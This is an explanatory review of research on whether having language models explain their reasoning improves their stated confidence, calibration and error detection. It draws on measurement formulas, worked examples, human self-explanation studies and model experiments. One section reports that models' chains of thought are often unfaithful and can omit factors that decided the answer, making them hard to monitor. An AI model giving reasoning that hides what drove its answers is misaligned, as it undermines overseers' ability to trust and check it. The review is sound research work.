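# Does Requiring an AI System to Explain Its Reasoning Improve Its Calibration and Its Detection of Its Own Errors?

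## What the question asks and how the answer is measured

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its answers to questions tend to read just as smoothly when wrong as when right, so a user who can't check an answer would like some other sign of whether to trust it. The model can give a numerical estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. It can also write an explanation that gives grounds for the answer. Researchers have asked whether writing the explanation makes the estimate more accurate and whether it helps the model identify its own wrong answers.

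The standard for judging such numbers comes from weather forecasting. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Glenn Brier published a score for probability forecasts in the *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950, and researchers now use it for language models.

Requiring a model to explain its reasoning could help or hurt its calibration and error detection. Written reasoning gives the model more information for estimating its chance of being right, and may reveal gaps in the argument. But the same model writes the reasoning and the answer, and a fluent argument for a wrong answer may only raise its confidence in that answer. Experiments have produced conflicting results, partly because they test different things under the name "explanation", and partly because some common measures can improve for reasons unrelated to how well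 a model judges its own answers.

Developers publish little that would help answer this question. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of test results but no calibration figures. The evidence comes mostly from academic experiments, most of which used models from 2023 to 2025.

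### How a model writes an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, adds one of them to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer $y$, made of $T$ tokens, to a question $x$ is therefore a product:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

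Here $y_{<t}$ stands for everything the model has written before token $t$. The model's own earlier sentences enter the computation of the next token in the same way as the user's question. If the model has just written that a bridge opened before the war, it becomes more likely to give a date before the war, whether or not that sentence was true.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how much the preceding text can matter when the answer itself does not change. They took answers from five open models of seven to nine billion parameters and read off the probability that each model gave to the same words in different surroundings. After the bare question, the average was 0.149. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability, it was 0.732. (Part of that jump is unsurprising, since the model had picked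 those very words after that very prompt.)

Certainty also builds unevenly over the course of an explanation. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, a 2025 paper on the effects of written rationales, the experimenters fed a rationale to a model piece by piece, sampled 100 answers after each piece, and counted how many matched the final answer. The share mostly fluctuated, with a single sharp turn towards the answer, instead of rising gradually as they had expected.

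### Three activities that go by the name of explaining

A model can write out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers call this text a *chain of thought*. Developers train a *reasoning model*, usually by rewarding correct results, to write a long chain of thought every time. The reasoning comes after the question and before the answer and the confidence, so it can change both the answer and the confidence.

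A model can also justify an answer after giving it, so the order is question, answer, justification, confidence. The justification can then affect only the confidence, since the answer has already been given. The answer is also part of the model's input when it writes the justification, which gives some reason to expect the justification to support the answer rather than test it.

Criticism also starts from a finished answer, but the model is told to look for what is wrong with it. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested a similar prompt alongside a chain-of-thought prompt. They gave the model the question and a possible answer in a fresh session and asked, "How likely is the above answer to be correct?" They based the prompt on the observation that people often find it easier to spot other people's mistakes than their own.

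It also matters when the model reports its confidence. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) write confidence before reasoning as $P(\text{right} \mid x)$, which depends only on the question $x$, and confidence after answering as $P(\text{right} \mid x, z, \hat{y})$, which also depends on the reasoning $z$ and the answer $\hat{y}$. Suppose a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten. Before it starts reasoning, the correct figure is 60% on every attempt. Afterwards, the ideal figure is close to 100% on the six correct attempts and close to zero on the four wrong ones. An experimenter who asks for confidence after the reasoning instead of before it is therefore asking the model to estimate a different probability.

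Detecting an error is also a different achievement from correcting it. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, kept the two apart by design. In their illustration, a model has to say in what year the painter Jasper Johns commissioned a splash piece from the sculptor Richard Serra. It answers 1961 with 75% confidence; the right year is 1969. In a second stage the model gets its own reasoning back with an instruction to find flaws, notes that the reasoning rests on inexact biographical guesses, and lowers its confidence to 20%. The experimenters did not let it change the answer. That is detection without correction: the model has marked 1961 as doubtful, but nothing in the criticism supplies 1969. (On a yes-or-no question the two come to the same thing, because rejecting one answer leaves only the other.)

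### Stated confidence and token probability

Researchers measure a model's confidence in two main ways. One is *token probability*, the probability the model assigns to the answer, as in the product above. This product shrinks as the answer gets longer, so ten tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.35. Experimenters therefore often use the geometric mean, $p(y \mid x)^{1/T}$, which is 0.9 in this example.

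Token probability measures how naturally words follow one another, so a false statement can still score high. Xiong and colleagues give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", which is false even though every word fits. A chain of thought makes this problem worse. Once the reasoning has ended with "which leaves 12", the token "12" has a probability close to 1 as the answer, however bad the reasoning was.

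*Stated confidence* is a probability that the model writes out, such as "80%". Anyone can get it from any model, including commercial ones that hide their token probabilities, and it is what users see. But the model generates the "80" in the same way as the rest of its text, and nothing in that process forces the number to match any probability inside the model. In 2023, Xiong and colleagues found that models of the time, including GPT-4, mostly stated figures between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Small models from more recent families show the same pattern. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) drew ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, and fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%. Stated confidence clustered at high values for wrong answers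 too.

### Calibration, discrimination and a ten-question example

However a researcher measures a system's confidence, it can be good in two senses. *Calibration* means that confidence matches accuracy, so a fraction $p$ of the answers with confidence $p$ are right. *Discrimination* is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Psychologists make the same distinction in people, and *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two properties metacognitive calibration and metacognitive sensitivity.

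The usual measure of calibration is *expected calibration error* (ECE). The experimenter sorts $N$ answers into $M$ groups, or bins, by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Zero is perfect. The *Brier score* skips the bins and takes the squared difference between each confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $z_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

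$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

To measure discrimination alone, researchers use the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the average score over all possible pairs of one right answer and one wrong answer. A pair scores one point if the right answer has the higher confidence, half a point if the two tie and nothing otherwise. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) notes that 0.5 is the trivial result.

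Now take three imaginary models that each answer ten questions and get six right.

| Model | Confidence it states | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on all ten answers | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 90% on five right answers and one wrong; 30% on one right and three wrong | 0.06 | 0.162 | 0.79 |
| C | 60% on all ten answers | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Model A is overconfident. For Model B, five of the six answers at 90% confidence are right, a gap of about 0.067, and one of the four at 30% is right, a gap of 0.05. Weighted by the number of answers in each group, the average gap is 0.06. Model B's six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in fifteen pairs, the two are tied in eight, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in one. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 19/24, or 0.79. A user who double-checks every answer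 that Model B marks at 30% will catch three of the four errors and check one correct answer unnecessarily.

Model C is perfectly calibrated but detects none of its errors. Six of its ten answers are correct, which matches the 60% confidence it gives each one, but identical scores can't be used to identify the four wrong answers.

The Brier score responds to both calibration, which ECE measures, and discrimination, which AUROC measures. A standard decomposition splits it into a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating right answers from wrong, plus a term $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the accuracy. This term is 0.24 for all three models. Model A has a penalty of 0.09 and no credit. Model B has a penalty of less than 0.004 and a credit of about 0.08. Model C has no penalty and no credit.

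Results similar to Model C's occur in practice. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for well-calibrated confidence, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise, because the few confidence values the model used most often had moved closer to its average accuracy. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes correction methods that lower confidence on every question alike, which reduces ECE but does not better separate right answers from wrong ones. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in a test on medical questions, where Microsoft-Decision-1 was badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.331, but had an AUROC of 0.811. Its confidence values were too high to take literally but still useful for deciding which answers to check.

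AUROC is limited as a measure of self-knowledge because it doesn't account for how many answers were right. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, points to the M-ratio, a measure from psychology that compares how well a subject's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones with how well the subject does the task. Cacioli (2026) used the M-ratio in earlier versions of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* but dropped it because it requires a choice between two options, which open-ended questions don't offer. He replaced it with the share of the uncertainty about correctness that the confidence removes. By that measure, Model B scores about 0.26 and Models A and C score zero. Model B's score is realistic, since four real models of seven to nine billion parameters scored between 0.15 and 0.30 on trivia questions.

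### How higher accuracy can pass for self-knowledge

Suppose Model A now writes a chain of thought before each answer, which raises its accuracy from 60% to 80%, but it still reports 90% confidence every time. Its ECE drops from 0.30 to 0.10, and its Brier score drops from 0.33 to 0.17, nearly as good as Model B's. Its AUROC stays at 0.5 because its confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

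Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, state the general rule. For a model with constant confidence $q$ and accuracy $a$,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = |a - q|, \qquad \mathrm{Brier} = q^2 + a(1 - 2q)$$

As long as the model is overconfident and its stated confidence is above 50%, any gain in accuracy lowers both. A gain in accuracy can also raise ECE. If reasoning raised Model C's accuracy to 80% while its stated confidence stayed at 60%, its ECE would rise from 0 to 0.20, and reasoning would appear to have harmed its calibration.

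This problem also arises in practice. Across 40 comparisons between pairs of models, Yang and colleagues found that the bigger the lead in accuracy, the bigger the apparent lead in calibration (a correlation of −0.67). They then controlled for accuracy in several ways, including keeping only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, and reweighting one model's answers until its accuracy matched the other's. For the improved Model A, reweighting means counting each of its eight right answers as 0.75 and each of its two wrong ones as 2, which returns the ECE to 0.30. When they compared the open models Qwen3 and GPT-OSS under different reasoning settings, the ranking by stated confidence reversed in half or more of the cases in some conditions.

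The reweighting can mislead, though. A model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer is calibrated, but if its results are reweighted to 60% accuracy, its ECE becomes 0.20. The procedure penalises a model for raising its confidence in step with its accuracy, so a reversal does not prove that the original ranking was wrong. AUROC does not have this problem, because it compares right answers with wrong ones and does not depend on how many there are of each.

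AUROC means very little when a model makes very few errors. Suppose that reasoning lets Model B correct the three wrong answers it had marked at 30%, and that it now gives those answers 90%. It then has nine right answers out of ten, but its AUROC falls from 0.79 to 0.44 because its only remaining error is one it was already sure about. Strong current models have this problem on easy tests. On one set of questions in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, the language model GPT-6 Luna made only four errors per language, too few to estimate its discrimination.

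### What a fair test needs

The cleanest comparison uses the same model with and without the explanation, because two different models also differ in training, and a gap between them may have nothing to do with the explanation. The comparison should also have similar accuracy in both conditions or include a measure of discrimination, preferably both. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), for instance, includes factual questions on which long reasoning does little to improve accuracy. When the explanation comes after a fixed answer, as in justification and the kind of criticism that Mei and colleagues studied, accuracy cannot change, so it is the same in both conditions.

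The experimenter also has to measure confidence the same way with and without an explanation. This is hard with token probability, which depends on the preceding text, because the explanation changes that text. In Kim and Kang's experiment, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702. On the same answers, token probability scored 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answer, so whether it did better than stated confidence depended on the text before the answer.

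Cacioli found that his automatic grader had marked 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's as wrong, because it failed when the right name appeared in a longer sentence. Correcting the labels overturned his ranking of the models. A model that explains itself will often write longer answers, so a grader with the same fault would mark more of its correct answers wrong.

Finally, researchers need to measure an explanation's effect on readers separately. An explanation might help a person see that an answer is wrong without changing the model's stated confidence. It might also make the stated confidence more accurate but lead the person to believe a wrong answer. Measuring this effect requires an experiment in which people, or a second model in their place, judge right and wrong answers with and without the explanation. The formulas above then apply to the readers' confidence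 as well.

### Why an explanation need not be true to be useful

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation describes what produced the answer. Models' explanations are often unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful chains of thought even on naturally worded prompts, though less often in models trained to reason at length. Faithfulness is different from monitorability. *Lie to Me* (2026) recounts that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if its reasoning leaves out factors that mattered.

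An unfaithful explanation can still improve calibration, because calibration is only the match between confidence and the frequency of right answers. In the splash piece example, even if the model produced 1961 through some loose association between the two artists' names and the biographical reasoning played no part, the criticism still showed that the model could not recall a date. If answers given without a remembered date are wrong more often, the model was right to lower its confidence to 20%. A faithful explanation can also accompany poor calibration. For example, a model that misremembers a formula can describe exactly how it used the formula and still report 95% confidence in the result, which is far too high.

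The evidence that unfaithful reasoning and uncertainty go together is suggestive at most. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measured how far a model's final answer depended on reasoning steps that did not logically support it. The more the answer depended on such steps, the more widely the model's probability was spread over possible answers, with correlations from 0.48 to 0.88 across all the models and datasets. A companion measure of unfaithfulness over the whole chain of thought had no clear link to this spread. A wide spread also indicates only that the model is uncertain, not that its answer is wrong.

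An explanation with no visible gaps may still be unfaithful and leave out what decided the answer, which limits what it can establish. A visible gap does count against the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* concludes that a chain of thought is often more useful for discounting an unreliable answer than for certifying a correct one.

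## What explaining does for the people who explain

Much of the appeal of making a model explain itself comes from experience with people. A student explaining a proof may get stuck at a line that seemed clear a minute earlier, and then knows which line to reread. Psychologists have plenty of evidence that explaining helps people learn. They have less evidence, with more mixed results, that it helps people judge how much they know, which is the human counterpart of calibration and discrimination.

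### Explaining as a way of learning

Learners who explain material to themselves tend to do better on later tests of it, which psychologists call the self-explanation effect. In a 2018 meta-analysis, Bisra and colleagues pooled 69 measurements of the effect, each comparing learners who were instructed to explain with learners who were not. The average effect was $g = 0.55$, meaning that the learners instructed to explain scored 0.55 standard deviations higher on average. If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average explainer above about 71% of the comparison group.

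Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) breaks these results down by what the learner had to explain:

| What the prompt asked for | Effect on learning ($g$) | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of a concept in the material | 0.87 | 13 |
| A part of the material, such as a paragraph | 0.68 | 12 |
| The reasons for someone else's decision | 0.43 | 8 |
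| The reasons for one's own decision | 0.42 | 20 |
| One's own planning or performance | 0.19 | 3 |

Many experimenters ask a language model to justify its answer, and that kind of request belongs in the row with 0.42. The last row covers metacognitive prompts, and its three effects are too few and too small to distinguish from zero.

Some of the benefit may come from extra study time. The average effect was 0.72 in studies where the explainers took longer than the comparison group and 0.41 where both took equally long, but the difference was not significant and only five effects came from equal-time studies. The effect was also larger when the comparison group received no explanation (0.67) than when it read a ready-made one (0.35).

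These numbers all measure learning, not calibration. A learner who became much better at recognizing what they didn't understand, but grasped the material no better, would add nothing to the 0.19 for metacognitive prompts. An overconfident student who only learns more will still become better calibrated, as Model A did when its accuracy rose.

### Judging one's own understanding

To study self-knowledge directly, researchers have students read several texts, predict how well they will do on a test of each, and then take the tests. They then compute the correlation between each student's predictions and scores. This measures discrimination, so a student whose predictions are all far too high can still get a perfect correlation.

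*To What Extent Do Situation-Model-Approach Interventions Improve Relative Metacomprehension Accuracy?* (Prinz, Golke and Wittwer, 2020) pooled 28 effects from such experiments, with 2,236 participants. Students who got no help had an average correlation of 0.14. Students who used one of seven techniques, including self-explaining, rereading and writing a summary after a delay, averaged 0.41. The overall effect was $g = 0.46$.

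The estimated effect of self-explaining alone was 0.34, with a confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.89, so the data are compatible with anything from slight harm to a large benefit. That estimate rests on two experiments with opposite results. In a 2019 experiment by Griffin and colleagues, the average correlation was 0.46 for self-explainers and 0.08 for the comparison group. In a 2014 experiment by Jaeger and Wiley, it was −0.05 for self-explainers and 0.18 for the comparison group.

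To account for why explaining might help, Prinz and colleagues use a theory that people cannot observe their own understanding and have to infer it from cues. Familiarity with the topic and the number of details people can recall are poor cues. How well they can connect the ideas in a text is a better one, and trying to explain the text provides it. Timing matters for some other techniques. Writing summaries improved students' predictions when they did it after reading all the texts, but not when they did it straight after each text. After a delay, students remember less of the exact wording, so what they can write depends more on what they understood. Students also seem to need to do the work themselves. In one experiment, those who drew a map of the concepts in a text judged their understanding more accurately than an untreated group, while those who received a finished map did not.

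### The illusion of explanatory depth

People think they understand how everyday things work better than they do, and they often discover this when they try to explain one. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they first taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, and then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them. In the full procedure, participants also answered a question about each mechanism and read an expert's explanation before giving a final rating. Participants reported less understanding after writing their explanations than before.

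This is probably the most intuitive evidence that explaining reveals ignorance, but it applies to question answering less well than it seems to. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Folkscience* (Keil, 2003) attributes this overestimate to properties of explanatory understanding that other kinds of knowledge lack. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) likewise describes adults as much more accurate about their knowledge of procedures, narratives and facts. Many calibration tests for language models consist of factual questions, where people overestimate their knowledge less and an explanation therefore has less to correct.

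A lower rating also doesn't show that the person has found a particular gap in their understanding, though researchers assumed for two decades that it did. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* tested this assumption in three preregistered studies and reports that people also lower their ratings after trying to explain something unrelated. Someone who fails to explain a zipper and then lowers their rating for speedometers has learned only that they generally overrate their understanding. That could improve their calibration, but it doesn't tell them which of their beliefs are wrong.

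Part of the illusion may come from misunderstanding the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts make it work. If so, having to write out the mechanism shows them which kind of knowledge the researcher meant.

The effect of explaining also depends on the kind of explanation. Fernbach, Rogers, Fox and Sloman, whose abstract Kling quotes in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, found that people who had to explain in detail how a government policy works came to think they understood it less well, and their attitudes became more moderate. People who listed reasons for their policy preferences showed neither effect.

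### Reasons for an answer and reasons against it

*Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports the human experiments closest to the tests on language models. Participants answered two-option general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome, and gave a probability from 50% to 100% that their answer was right.

In Experiment 1, 68 people answered ten questions in the ordinary way. For ten more questions of matched difficulty, they first wrote every reason they could find for and against each option and rated each reason's strength. In Experiment 2, people chose an answer first, then wrote one reason supporting it, one contradicting it, or one of each, before giving the probability. In the table, overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, and the calibration penalty is the part of the Brier score that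 measures miscalibration. Each cell gives the value without reasons, then with them.

| Reasons written | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence | Calibration penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both options | 62.9% → 66.9% | 72.0% → 69.7% | 0.091 → 0.028 | 0.022 → 0.005 |
| One supporting reason | 62.4% → 62.2% | 72.2% → 71.6% | 0.098 → 0.094 | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One contradicting reason | 63.8% → 65.3% | 71.3% → 70.4% | 0.074 → 0.052 | 0.015 → 0.009 |
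| One of each | 64.5% → 64.6% | 71.2% → 70.3% | 0.067 → 0.057 | 0.012 → 0.006 |

A supporting reason did nothing. Koriat and colleagues concluded that people already think of supporting reasons when they judge an answer, so writing one down adds little. The result also counts against the idea that any extra effort improves calibration. A contradicting reason significantly reduced the calibration penalty, and people found it hard to come up with one: the experimenters excluded 11 of the 66 people in that group because they had written only or mostly supporting reasons. (Including them did not change the conclusion.)

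The evidence that writing only a contradicting reason works better than writing one of each is weaker. The calibration penalty fell by 0.006 in both groups, but the fall was significant only in the group that wrote a contradicting reason alone. The experiment therefore does not establish that adding a supporting reason weakens the effect. It might do so because people who wrote both often gave a contradicting reason that merely qualified the supporting one. Another 44 people wrote a reason for each option before choosing, and their calibration did not improve.

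The large drop in overconfidence in Experiment 1, 0.063, came mostly from more right answers (0.040) rather than lower confidence (0.023). The rise in accuracy was not itself significant, so it may partly be luck. The part of the Brier score that rewards separating right answers from wrong ones doubled from 0.009 to 0.018, but that change was not significant either. The experiment does show better calibration, but whether people also became better at picking out their wrong answers remains open.

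The benefit of giving contradicting reasons appears to be limited. People's confidence in an answer correlated at 0.66 with the strength of the first reason they gave for it, but at −0.02 with the strength of the first reason against it and at exactly zero with the strength of the first reason for the rejected option. Koriat and colleagues suggest that giving contradicting reasons helps by lowering confidence in general, while people still rely on the supporting evidence to decide how sure to be about each question.

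The benefit does not always appear outside the laboratory. In *Insightful or wishful* (2010), lawyers predicted how their cases would turn out, and some also had to write down why they might fail to achieve their goals. Doing so did not improve their calibration. One possible reason is that the outcome of a case depends on events that lawyers cannot find by searching their memory, whereas people can sometimes recall the answer to a trivia question.

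### Explaining to oneself and explaining to a listener

A language model usually writes its explanation for someone else. In people, an audience might help, because the speaker has to work out what the listener knows and fill in the gaps, but it might also distract the speaker from the material. Earlier experiments had mixed results. In a 2008 study by Rittle-Johnson, Saylor and Swygert, children who explained a solution to their mothers did better on new kinds of problems than children who explained it to themselves. Roscoe and Chi found the reverse that same year with explanations for an imaginary fellow student, but their self-explainers could explain throughout the study period, while the others could explain only once, at the end.

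In *Learning by writing explanations*, Lachner, Jacob and Hoogerheide (2021) compared students writing an explanation for a fictitious student, writing one for themselves, recalling the material from memory, and a baseline condition. In a laboratory experiment with 147 students, explaining had no effect. In a field experiment, 50 students went through every condition. Only explaining to themselves improved their ability to apply the material to new problems compared with the control conditions, and it did so more than explaining to the fictitious student.

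The same researchers added their results to a running meta-analysis and found a small benefit of explaining to a fictitious student, $g = 0.22$. Kobayashi had estimated it at 0.48 in an earlier version from 2018. Spoken explanations helped more than written ones, perhaps because writers have less sense of an audience. Writing an explanation for an absent reader is the human task most like what models do, so this difference gives less reason to expect a similar benefit in models.

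These are again effects on learning. Lachner and colleagues also cite a 2013 study of self-knowledge by Fukaya, which had a more encouraging result. Students who explained a text to a fictitious student judged their understanding more accurately than students who only expected to explain it or who only listed keywords. An audience may therefore help students see what they have not understood, even if it adds little to what they learn from writing.

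### The argument from people to models

The argument that explaining should improve a model's confidence has three premises:

1. Writing an explanation exposes gaps in what the explainer knows.
2. The explainer notices those gaps.
3. Noticing them lowers the explainer's confidence, and lowers it more for wrong answers than for right ones.

None of them requires the explainer to remember anything for long, which matters because a language model ordinarily does not learn from one conversation to the next. Writing an explanation for one user leaves it no better informed when another user asks the same thing. The self-explanation effect, as a lasting gain in knowledge, therefore has no counterpart across conversations. It has the most evidence of the human results, but it carries over least to models. Within a conversation, an explanation can still affect the confidence that the model states.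 Koriat and colleagues measured confidence straight after people had written their reasons, so the effect they found could occur in a model.

It is unclear how often explaining exposes a model's gaps. A person who doesn't know how a zipper works runs out of things to write, but a model that lacks a fact can fill the gap with a plausible sentence. The model can also write that it is guessing, as in the splash piece example, and a step that doesn't follow from the previous one is visible in the text whether a person or a model wrote it. The premise that explaining exposes gaps is therefore more credible for faulty steps than for missing facts. Models also lack the help that people get from forgetting. When a model explains a document in its input, the exact wording is still there, so it can produce a good summary by copying.

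Here, a model counts as noticing a gap if the gap affects what it writes next. But once it has answered, it is in the same position as the people in Experiment 2, who had trouble naming even one reason against their choice. Experimenters have tried to address this by telling models to look for flaws in their answers.

The premise about confidence is the weakest, even for people. Giving contradicting reasons improved their calibration, but the strength of those reasons was almost unrelated to how sure they were of each answer. Explaining how a zipper works made them think they knew less about other things. The best human evidence for a more selective effect comes from an experiment by Griffin and colleagues, but Jaeger and Wiley did not find the same effect. A model may also describe a flaw and then report the same confidence as before. If explaining only lowered all of an overconfident model's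 confidence ratings, its developer could get the same result by subtracting ten points from each one.

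## Reasoning before answering, compared with answering at once

Koriat and colleagues found that participants' calibration improved slightly when they wrote a reason against their answer, but not when they wrote a reason for it. A model that reasons before answering can write either kind of text. It can settle on a conclusion early and collect support for it, or it can try several candidates, object to its own steps and go back. Experiments on models from 2024 and 2025 have produced conflicting results on whether reasoning first improves calibration, partly because the models reasoned in different styles and the experimenters measured confidence in different ways.

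### Long reasoning against ordinary reasoning

The most favourable results come from Yoon and colleagues, who compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. They compared R1-Distill-Qwen, OR1-Preview and QwQ with the same ordinary model, Qwen2.5-Instruct. There was one pair each from the GLM and EXAONE families. The sixth comparison was between Qwen3 with its long reasoning switched on and the same model with it switched off.

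Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA consist of short factual questions. The other four sets are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of two hard multiple-choice exams, SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro. The prompt had the model reason step by step to an answer, then reason about how confident to be, and then pick one of ten labelled ranges, from "Almost no chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). The ordinary models received the same prompt, so they also reasoned before answering. The main comparison is between long reasoning and ordinary reasoning, and only some of the follow-up tests include a model that answers at once.

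The factual questions are the most informative because long reasoning often lowered accuracy on them and otherwise barely raised it. Each cell gives the ordinary model's result, then the reasoning model's.

| Pair | Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, R1-Distill-Qwen | TriviaQA | 71.8% → 72.7% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, R1-Distill-Qwen | NonambigQA | 51.7% → 49.1% | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
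| GLM-4, GLM-Z1 | TriviaQA | 81.4% → 82.4% | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 |
| GLM-4, GLM-Z1 | NonambigQA | 64.0% → 57.0% | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5, EXAONE-Deep | TriviaQA | 71.5% → 68.7% | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 |
| EXAONE-3.5, EXAONE-Deep | NonambigQA | 51.1% → 45.2% | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.721 → 0.743 |

GLM-Z1's accuracy on NonambigQA was seven percentage points lower than GLM-4's, so it must have reported lower confidence to have a lower ECE. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, average confidence fell from about 89% for GLM-4 to 78% for GLM-Z1, and from about 81% for Qwen2.5-Instruct to 69% for R1-Distill-Qwen.

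On the exams, much of the improvement in ECE came from higher accuracy. EXAONE's accuracy on the mathematical part of SuperGPQA rose from 34.3% to 57.1%, and its ECE fell from 0.336 to 0.205. By the same arithmetic, its average confidence rose from about 68% to 78%, so its calibration improved because it got more questions right, though its AUROC also rose, from 0.590 to 0.645.

Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model was better on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. The three exceptions all concern AUROC on exam questions. An ordinary model tended to report 95% confidence when its worked-out answer appeared among the options, and 85% when it had to choose the nearest option. Yoon and colleagues call this an unearned advantage, since the options gave the hint. But the hint still helps a user decide which answers to check, so it is reasonable to count these as real exceptions.

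The tally needs two corrections. First, it misses an exception because the main tables omit ECE for the exams. The appendix shows that R1-Distill-Qwen had a slightly higher ECE than Qwen2.5-Instruct on the mathematical part of MMLU-Pro (0.105 against 0.094). Second, in the first version of the paper, the rows for Qwen3 with long reasoning match QwQ's to the third decimal on all six question sets, almost certainly because of a copying mistake. Adding the exception and leaving out Qwen3 gives 26 of 30.

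The conclusion about Qwen3 probably still holds. In a follow-up test with separate results for Qwen3, the models chose a verbal label with no percentage attached. Long reasoning lowered Qwen3's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.169 to 0.079 and raised its AUROC from 0.673 to 0.778. Both conditions used the same trained model, so this comparison isolates the effect of reasoning better than a comparison between two separately trained models.

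Other follow-up tests show that the size of the benefit depends on details of the procedure:

- **Writing a number.** When the models wrote a probability directly instead of choosing a range, most of the ECE advantage on NonambigQA disappeared. R1-Distill-Qwen scored 0.380 against 0.374 for Qwen2.5-Instruct, and GLM-Z1 did clearly worse than GLM-4 (0.306 against 0.217). The reasoning models still had the higher AUROC in all eight comparisons.
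- **Random sampling.** The main experiments always took the most probable next token. When R1-Distill-Qwen instead drew its tokens at random, as its developers recommend, it kept its lower ECE but lost its small lead in AUROC (0.767 against 0.769 on TriviaQA).
- **More help for the ordinary model.** EXAONE-3.5 did better on NonambigQA when it had to split its reasoning into four steps and give its confidence after each. Its ECE fell to 0.269, below the 0.288 of its reasoning counterpart.

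The reasoning models usually kept an advantage on at least one measure, but which one depended on how the experimenters asked them for their confidence.

### Stopping the reasoning partway

If the reasoning itself improves a model's stated confidence, that confidence should become more accurate as the reasoning proceeds. Yoon and colleagues illustrate how this might work with a question about which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. They cut off R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning at successive points and asked for an answer each time. The model always answered Cleisthenes, which is correct. Its confidence rose when it mentioned that he had created the council, dropped when it considered Pericles instead, and rose again after it ruled Pericles out.

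A single question can't show whether such movements make confidence more accurate, so they repeated the procedure on the two factual sets. They cut each chain of thought at every 10% of its length, from 0% to 100%, added text that ended the reasoning, and recorded the answer and the confidence. They chose factual questions because accuracy on them changes little when the reasoning ends early.

The reasoning models improved steadily as they saw more of their own reasoning. Their Brier scores and ECE tended to fall, their AUROC tended to rise, and most of these trends were statistically significant. Qwen3's ECE was the exception. The ordinary models mostly showed no significant trend, and a few got worse. On NonambigQA, their Brier scores were best at 0%, before they had written any reasoning.

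When ordinary models answered factual questions, reasoning first did not improve the calibration of their stated confidence and sometimes worsened it. This result is easy to miss because the paper's title and main tables concern the advantages of reasoning models.

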